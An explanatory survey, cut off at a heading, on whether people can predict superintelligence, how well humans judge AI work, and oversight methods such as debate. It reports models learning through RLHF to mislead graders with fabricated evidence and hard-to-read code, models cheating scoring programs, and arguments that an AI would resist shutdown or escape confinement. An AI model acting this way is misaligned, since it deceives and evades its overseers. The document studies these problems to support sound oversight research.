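The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", and says that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Yet Vinge made several predictions about what would follow. He wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, that human extinction was possible, and that people couldn't keep such a machine confined. To support the last claim, he asks readers to imagine being prisoners of masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argues that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would set them free.

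The prison argument is persuasive because readers can picture themselves as the prisoner. Vinge calls a mind that only thinks faster than ours *weakly* superhuman. A *strongly* superhuman mind would differ from ours more in the way ours differs from a dog's, and he doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. The limit he sees on prediction mostly concerns strongly superhuman minds, but the prisoner in the story is only weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind could presumably escape too, if it could do everything a fast human can, but the story doesn't show that it would want to.

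When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated these ideas by email, Vinge put his claim more modestly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He joked that he had no business speculating, then ranked several scenarios by likelihood. The ranking is consistent with his claim, because progress can be harder to understand than the steam engine and still be partly predictable.

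The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to have proved that a superintelligence is unpredictable. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof and adds that unpredictability is related to incomprehensibility but isn't the same thing. For example, a chess player may fail to foresee a move but understand it perfectly a minute later.

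At most, the proof rules out predicting *every* decision. A beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy allows for this. He says only that people can't predict such a system "precisely and consistently", and that they may still do better than chance. It is also doubtful that someone who could predict every decision would have to be as intelligent as the system. A clerk with a chess program's code, enough paper and a few centuries could work out each of its moves without being any good at chess. His predictions would come too late to be useful, but only because he works slowly.

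At the end of the same paper, Yampolskiy writes that an agent's ultimate goals can be anything, but he predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will adopt the same intermediate goals, which come down to a drive to become as intelligent as possible. Critics complain about this combination of saying that people could not understand an advanced AI and predicting what it will do. Whether this is consistent depends on whether one can predict where an agent will end up without predicting how it will get there.

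### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky thinks one can. He has written of a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Chess is the easiest place to see it. Players have Elo ratings, which summarise their past results, and someone rated D points above her opponent has an expected score per game of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point advantage has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The weaker player can expect about one point from eleven games, although he can't say which moves will beat him. If he could foresee them all, he could play them himself and would have a higher rating. Yampolskiy gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its developers didn't know which move it would choose on each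 turn, only that it would try to win.

Someone can be sure of a result without knowing the steps that will lead to it. A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.99, although the opponent can probably foresee even fewer of that player's moves than those of a closer rival. But predicting the result in chess relies on a known goal, fixed rules and a record of games, and it isn't clear that people would have any of these for a superintelligence.

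Knowing the stronger player's goal matters most when predicting who will win a chess game. If somebody has bribed her to lose, her skill makes her defeat more certain. From her skill alone, we can infer only that she will probably get what she wants. Deep Blue's developers built it to win, but nobody knows in the same way what a superintelligence would want.

The fixed rules of chess leave room for one player to be much better than another. Katja Grace's 2022 essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls this room *headroom*. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, so a superintelligence could only draw with a careful child. In chaotic systems such as the weather, even a much better forecaster may not see much further ahead. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but says it isn't obvious. Outside a game, the stronger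 side can also discover actions that nobody knew were possible, and the weaker side can sometimes refuse to take part.

The 400 points come from games that people have already played. Nobody has competed with a superintelligence, so nobody knows how big the gap would be, or whether one number could cover both science and persuasion. A good theory can make up for the lack of past results. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gives an example in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had to work out whether the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. They understood nuclear reactions fairly well and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. There is no comparable theory of superintelligent minds.

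The chess reply therefore supports the conditional prediction that a superintelligence would probably get its way if it wanted something that conflicted with human survival and had enough room to outperform humans. The reply does not establish whether it would want such a thing.

### Means that suit many goals

People who expect a catastrophe usually answer that they don't need to know an AI's goal, because very different goals favour the same means. A system will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Money, energy and computing power are also useful for most purposes. Researchers call staying on and acquiring such resources *convergent instrumental goals*. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle for red cubes, but both need energy and may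 end up fighting over it.

Grace accepts that this reasoning applies to many maximisers, systems that always choose whatever action best serves their goal, but she doubts whether AI systems will be like that. Someone could build a household robot from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might keep the house tidy without looking for a cleverer way to do so or for ways to protect itself. Grace thinks buyers may prefer systems somewhere between this robot and a maximiser, because a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would cause its owner trouble. Since she wrote, companies have competed to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. This counts somewhat against her more reassuring scenarios, though such agents may still be far from maximisers.

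Many goals also must be achieved too soon for seeking power to be worthwhile. For example, a player who cares only about winning her current timed game shouldn't use that time to save up for a better coach.

Grace's best objection is that power can be useful for almost every goal without being worth the effort for most of them. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would help if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that it would be a ridiculous way to find romance. A superintelligence would presumably find it easier, but the list of useful means doesn't show how much easier.

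Grace also doubts that being cleverer than any individual would be enough for an AI to prevail over humanity. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people share what they learn and build on it. A system slightly cleverer than any one person would still have to compete with what people have built together. She admits that AI may be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, in which case people's advantage wouldn't last long.

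Finally, she rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ somewhat from the rest of ours and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. Someone could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, but then the prediction about AI depends on such differences and not just on the idea that something powerful has the wrong goals.

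### Options for which people have no concepts

People often say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to insects. In the 1998 debate collected by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney replied that insects predict people quite well at their own level. Butterflies avoid large animals, including us, and cockroaches thrive in our buildings. We might likewise predict the parts of a superior mind's behaviour that matter to us. However, insects evolved their instincts over millions of years among larger animals, as those with worse instincts died, and people would have no such history with a superintelligence.

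Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* develops the comparison through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release each one beside a colony to kill it. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have forbidden this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

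The story shows a weakness in the chess reply. Ants that knew what the humans enjoyed could have correctly predicted that many anteaters would die. They would probably have concluded, wrongly, that ants would be safer. In chess, the result a player can predict is also the one she cares about. But people could be right that a superintelligence would achieve its goal and still not know what that would mean for them.

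Instructions have the same problem. In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, they lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Humans who may only give information do no better, because they can't explain infectious disease to an ant. The ants must either permit actions they can't judge or go without most of the help. People who write rules for a superintelligence might face the same choice.

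Conitzer can't give an example of an option that no human has thought of, since any option he described would be one a human had thought of. He could still be right that such options exist, just as someone in the tenth century could have been right to expect that later armies would have weapons she couldn't imagine. Any list of the ways AI could cause a disaster is therefore probably incomplete, but so is any list of the ways it could achieve its goals harmlessly. The missing items aren't in themselves a reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

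Conitzer also considers the possibility that AI will never be so far beyond our understanding, or that people could learn to follow its reasoning with enough help. In either case, we could still usefully take part in its decisions. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp.

### Cegłowski's criticism and MIRI's reply

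Cegłowski thinks fear of superintelligence rests on guesswork about minds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a point-by-point answer, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.

One of his arguments is that the physicist Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't talk a cat into a cat carrier. MIRI replies that Hawking could have hired somebody to do it, and that a machine with an internet connection could do the same, as well as trade shares, send emails and rent computers. This is a good reply because it relies on the modern economy, which people understand, and doesn't require insight into a superior mind.

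Cegłowski and MIRI also disagree about motives. Cegłowski expects complex minds to have complex motives. He thinks the paper clip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips, would very likely spend its time writing poems about paper clips instead. MIRI answers that an agent which compares plans by the expected number of paper clips will choose to build a factory. That follows from how MIRI has defined the agent, but the dispute is about whether a real system would choose that way. Cegłowski's prediction is no better supported. He compares today's understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy and says we are badly wrong about many things without knowing which, and if he is right, he can't be confident about the poems either.

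The exchange about laziness is more productive. Cegłowski argues that a brilliant machine might not do much, since his most brilliant acquaintance, a roommate, did little except play video games. MIRI replies that a system that maximises something is easier to specify than one with limited ambitions, and that companies have more to gain from systems that solve many practical problems. The disagreement is then about what engineers will build and what customers will pay for, and people can collect evidence about that.

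Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody can test it by experiment. MIRI concedes that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". It says that people must rely more on abstract argument when experiments are dangerous, and should prefer arguments that are more likely to work if their conclusion is true than if it is false. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because no conclusion about superintelligence has yet turned out true or false. MIRI also lists five beliefs it would have to keep to go on disagreeing with him. One is that AI could improve itself fast enough to double its abilities in closer to weeks than years. Researchers can at least look for signs of that in existing systems.

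### What the objection does to predictions of safety

The objection that people can't predict a mind they don't understand weakens predictions of safety as much as predictions of danger. It applies to confident claims that a superintelligence would be too wise to hurt anyone, or that its makers could easily contain it. Not knowing what a superintelligence would do is also no reason not to worry, because someone who has no idea what it would do can't call the risk low.

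Yampolskiy can't call the risk high either. He writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. That would be alarming if the system chose a path at random, but an intelligent system doesn't, even if its choices surprise us. People also can't estimate the risk by treating every outcome as equally likely, because the result depends on how they divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "people survive" and "people die out", the risk of extinction is 50%. Splitting survival into living well and living badly lowers it to 33% without any new information about AI.

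Some predictions about an AI don't depend on understanding its thoughts. Chemists can be confident that even a superintelligence couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because they know the relevant laws very well. Predicting which systems companies will build, and what they will let those systems do, requires judging people rather than imagining a superior mind, though such predictions are often wrong.

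People can also still make conditional predictions, such as that a system which single-mindedly pursued a distant goal would resist being switched off if it could. Researchers can look for such behaviour in weaker systems, though a stronger one might act differently. Estimating the risk also requires judging how likely the conditions are, and the chess reply doesn't help with that. Grace concludes that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

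## How well people judge the work of advanced AI

Judging work that an AI system has done should be easier than predicting a superintelligence, because the work is there to examine. Researchers usually test how well people judge such work by giving them examples whose quality someone else has already established and counting their mistakes. The answer that researchers treat as correct is called the *ground truth*.

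### Grading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training a model towards the answers people prefer makes its answers better or only makes the mistakes harder to see. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.)

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Graders had the passage, but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, graders had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it and write tests for it. The reading graders were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programming graders were 10 students. For each task, the graders judged the model's work on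 250 questions, before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it.

For the reading task, the reward in training came from an automatic scorer trained on human verdicts. One version was trained on people's judgements of this kind of answer, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbots' replies. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a scorer, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because graders in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

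| Training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All verdicts mistaken, before | All verdicts mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena scorer | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely improved at either task, but graders approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first scorer, graders ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

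Graders kept trying after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so graders relied on their own tests, which the code tended to pass. One of its programs passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the grader's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

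The graders had only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 3,800 words. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read that much. The results therefore apply to hurried graders, though Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous visitors who spend perhaps a minute on each verdict. Today's systems also far surpass the small models in the study, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

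More time alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies that gave people longer to check a model's answers. Each question had two possible answers and was about law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. The researchers picked questions so that the model was right on three out of four, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

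In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. On their own they were right 55% of the time, and after questioning the model for several minutes, 71%. If they had always accepted its answers, they would have scored 75% but caught none of its mistakes. They did show some skill, because they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. Half of them had first read arguments the model had written for both answers. These people did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but not clearly better overall.

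For the second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half also received a list of points to look into, written by the model. The list didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Specialists who read the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would be useful to a non-expert.

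Participants were more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of the 39 people offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues explain this by *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who checks three statements in a long answer and finds them true may come to trust its conclusion, even though the fourth statement is wrong.

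That is probably part of the explanation, but ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. So the questions were hard enough that people made mistakes even with no AI answer to confirm. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered scores in the main study, but their results show how much individual judges can differ.

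Recchia and colleagues describe a "dependency trap". People most want AI's help on questions where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to get, but they need expert judgement to be confident in the AI's answers.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues got a result that looked more hopeful, with people who consulted a model doing better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests participants did well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy only works while people know things the model doesn't, and it doesn't require them to spot a bad argument.

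### Whether AI saves time

People can also misjudge what AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

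Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These programmers were fairly good at forecasting how long each task would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. The effect of AI is harder to judge because a programmer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. Some of them also said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

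The programmers in the trial reported their own hours after each task, so the measured times were not entirely independent of them. The researchers could compare some of these reports with screen recordings, and they labelled 143 hours of video in detail. Since the programmers believed that AI was saving them time, any wishful reporting would probably hide a slowdown rather than create one. A bigger limitation is that the programmers were experts working on large projects they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the same holds elsewhere.

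The follow-up shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% *less* time for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no saving, since their ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more, respectively.

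METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50). Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours alone.

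Leaving out a few tasks of that kind can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a programmer has five tasks that each take two hours by hand, on which AI saves 10%, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts her total work from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63%. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 10%.

METR thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. So a programmer who now says AI makes her faster may well be right. But the first trial is still good evidence that she could be wrong, even after many hours of experience, and METR remains wary of programmers' reports of very large gains.

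### Writing the answer key

A grader who accepts a convincing mistake makes an AI system look better than it is. Mistakes in an answer key usually make the system look worse than it is, because it gets no credit for a correct answer that differs from the key.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but when Epoch AI reviewed the whole set, it found errors in 42% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were right and promised a thorough human review. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, published that June, shows that Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier (38%). So the errors were not confined to problems at the edge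 of what mathematicians can do.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark of 500 problems, and found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 it examined. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that these were problems OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and that at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The 59.4% figure is not the error rate for the whole benchmark, because o3 would have had trouble with any problems that were impossible to get right.

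In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem, so a programmer who fixed the tool but called the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

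An audit of this kind is good at finding tests that are too strict but often misses ones that are too lenient. If a test accepts bad code, models pass it easily, and the problem never gets onto the list of suspicious ones. OpenAI also found reason to think some scores were too high because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

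SWE-bench Verified came from an earlier clean-up in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. After auditing it in 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be both broken and solved. Either some tests are too lenient, or the models guessed or remembered requirements that the descriptions left out. In both cases, part of the rise came from something other than better programming.

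### Scoring a system that cheats

People can agree about everything a system did and still disagree about its score. METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranging from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how one counts the attempts in which the model cheated.

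A system cheats when, for example, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Counting such attempts as successes raises the estimate, and counting them as failures lowers it. Someone who wants to know whether she can rely on the system to do a task should count them as failures. But neither label is right if she wants to know what the system could do without cheating, because the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. METR didn't regard its figures as robust, and people would have to decide what they want to measure before more careful observation could settle which figure is correct.

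### Persuasion

Graders have to resist bad arguments as well as notice them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

These results should worry anyone who plans to have people judge an AI's case for its own answer. But they don't show that the people who changed their minds judged badly. The money raised measures how much the AI influenced people, and some of them may have had good reasons to give money. To show that persuasion makes judgement worse, researchers have to know which side is right, as Wen and colleagues did when they counted the wrong answers that graders accepted.

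### Reviewing proofs and research

Mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs had two days for work that normally takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. They accepted a proof if its flaws were small and probably easy to fix, as journals do when they ask for minor revisions. Some proofs were close to that threshold, so the final scores depended partly on where the graders set it.

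Harvard published an account of such a grading exercise, with a chart of each reviewer's grade for each answer. An answer could be graded as needing minor revisions because it had mathematical errors or because it cited too little earlier work. Such grades measure whether a journal should publish a proof, which is slightly different from whether the proof is correct. Some correct answers were strange or clumsy, which presumably made them harder to check.

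Research with no single right answer is even harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

The original authors were well qualified to judge because they had worked on the same questions, but people who have already answered a question one way may undervalue a different approach. The study covers only two cases and uses the authors' verdict as the standard, so it provides some evidence about the agents but very little about how well people review AI research.

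### What showed that the judges were wrong

According to several of these findings, people misjudged AI's work, and in each case people also decided what the right judgement was. The table lists what they based that decision on.

| Mistaken judgement | What showed the mistake |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on reading answers (Wen and colleagues) | An answer that three to five people had chosen with no time limit |
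| Verdicts on programs (Wen and colleagues) | About 34 tests per problem, which people had written with no time limit |
| Verdicts on law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | Answers that specialists had verified |
| Estimates of time saved (Becker and colleagues) | Hours reported task by task, with and without AI |
| FrontierMath's problems and answers (Epoch AI) | Errors found in an AI-assisted review, and corrected answers |
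| SWE-bench Verified's tests (OpenAI) | Engineers who compared the tests with the problem descriptions |

These findings aren't self-undermining, because they cast doubt on only some human judgements and the evidence for them doesn't depend on those judgements. A person can doubt verdicts that graders reached in three minutes and still trust an answer that several people agreed on after reading the whole passage. The programmers reported both their mistaken impression of AI's effect and the hours that contradicted it, but recording the time spent on one task is much easier than estimating the effect of AI on dozens.

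The standards can be wrong too, but mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to explain the whole rise of 24 percentage points in how often graders accepted wrong answers in the reading task. Wen and colleagues measured that rise using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same one both times, and any mistake in the key applied equally before and after. To explain the whole rise, the key would have to be wrong on at least 24% of those questions, and graders would have to have rejected the model's answer on all of them before training and accepted it on all of them afterwards.

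The audits of answer keys are easier to doubt, because experts had also approved the original problems in both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. One reason to believe the later experts is that they pointed to particular mistakes. Once someone points out that a test requires the name `get_annotation`, anybody can check that the description doesn't include it. But, as with proofs, it is harder to confirm that no mistakes are left, so the corrected versions probably still contain some.

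When there is no standard to check verdicts against, researchers can still measure how often judges agree, but judges who make the same mistakes will also agree. In the programming study, graders' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct, so anyone who looked only at their agreement would have overestimated their accuracy.

The standard used to check people's judgement can also disappear. METR could measure the effect of AI on programmers as long as the programmers were willing to do some of their work without it. As more of them refuse, researchers lose the comparison that exposed the mistake in 2025 and have to rely more on what programmers say. OpenAI had a similar problem with benchmarks. After it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it didn't recommend a replacement and asked the industry to have experienced developers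 build new benchmarks.

All the error rates in this section come from questions that somebody could answer. People would most like to rely on AI for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a long proof of an open problem is correct, or whether a new system is telling the truth about its own aims. Someone judging that kind of work might do worse than the people in these studies, because the work is harder, or better, because she has months and expert colleagues. Nobody has a record on such questions, so she can't use the recalibration rule to find out.

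## How oversight methods try to get sound verdicts from fallible judges

A judge who can't answer a hard question reliably may be able to answer an easier one that settles it. Few people can tell at a glance whether 8,633 is prime, but anyone who is told that it equals 89 × 97 can check the multiplication and see that it isn't prime. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let limited judges evaluate systems that surpass them at the task. Most of these methods replace a judgement that people make badly with one that they make better. They can fail if people also get the easier judgement wrong, or if it doesn't settle the harder one.

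### Combining judges

The simplest method is to ask several people and go with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, like any one of them.

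Majority voting also reduces accuracy when independent judges are each wrong more often than right. The graders who read the most misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task were right about 41.5% of the time. If five graders each had that chance of being right on every question and voted independently, the majority would be right about 34% of the time.

An average accuracy above 50% isn't enough either, because some questions mislead most judges. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy and each judge gets them right 90% of the time, while the rest are deceptive and each judge gets them right only 40% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right about 99% of the time on the easy questions and 32% on the deceptive ones, or 72% overall. But a panel of thousands would get almost every easy question right and almost every deceptive one wrong,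 scoring about 60%, which is worse than a single judge.

### Asking specialists what the answer is not

A question may need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can answer it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking each expert only to rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

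In their scheme, each question has K possible answers and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in her field is the right one. If she says no, she has ruled out one wrong answer. They then count how often the AI system avoids the answers that specialists ruled out. If that share is q, they estimate the system's accuracy as:

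(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The ruled-out answer is one of three wrong ones, so a system that is wrong 30% of the time will pick it in a third of those cases, or 10% of the time.

The method needs more data than an ordinary answer key. At 70% accuracy with four options, about 386 ruled-out answers give an estimate as precise as 100 known right answers.

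It also assumes that specialists don't rule out the right answer. Suppose 5% of the answers they rule out are right, and these mistakes are no more likely on questions that are hard for the system. The system with 70% accuracy would then appear to have about 61%. Each specialist's task is much easier than answering the whole question, but the formula triples the effect of any mistakes. Somebody also has to write a list of options that includes the right answer, which may be impossible for a question at the edge of human knowledge.

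### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

A debate can turn a long task into a short one. Suppose two systems disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers. The judge asks each for the sums of the first and second halves. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so the judge asks them to split that half in the same way. After at most ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up without adding the whole list.

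*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of debate for computations that involve chance. At each step, one system states the probability of a particular result, and the other accepts or challenges it. If the other system challenges it, the judge repeats that one step many times and compares the results with the stated probability. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, this method lets a judge decide questions that would take her far too long to work through herself.

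The method works only if an honest debater can find the faulty step. That is easy with a sum. In a long argument that a new drug is safe, both systems might be unable to say which of hundreds of plausible claims is wrong, even if one of them can tell that the conclusion is false. Researchers call this kind of argument an *obfuscated argument*. A newer kind of debate is meant to deal with such arguments, but the proof that it works needs further assumptions.

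Early experiments, mostly using questions about long texts, tested a simpler version in which debaters exchanged arguments and the judge chose a winner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in the first of these experiments, judges were often no more accurate than with simple baselines.

Later debate experiments had better results. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories, and the judges could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar experiment. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

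These judges could rely on the quotations being genuine, which gave them an easy and useful check. Judges of debates about science or policy often have no such check.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden texts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each copy made three contributions of up to 100 words. About half of the 507 non-expert participants began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

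People who read a debate went from 41.3% right to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, though the final score is not much better than tossing a coin. Those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started at different levels, and with about 100 people in each of the five conditions, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

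Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. After reading a debate, people who were at least 85% confident in their answer were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of readers were that confident, so overseers would still need another way to settle most of the questions.

Carro and colleagues also combined the judges' verdicts. After the debates, small groups were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote, and 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted for more. They call these the largest gains of any group method, but individuals in the same data were already right 61% of the time. The debates therefore seem to have helped more than combining the verdicts did. Letting people discuss the question in groups before giving a final answer made no difference.

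Discussion can even spread mistakes. In panels of seven copies of the same AI model, Carro and colleagues told some copies to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Copies in the minority changed their answer 16.5% of the time when they had been right and only 8.6% when they had been wrong. In panels of different models, those in the minority changed their answer 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% when wrong. The mixed panels were therefore better at correcting their members, as one would expect if different models make different mistakes.

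Debate also seems to help less as the gap between judge and system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues tested oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Debaters who tell the truth

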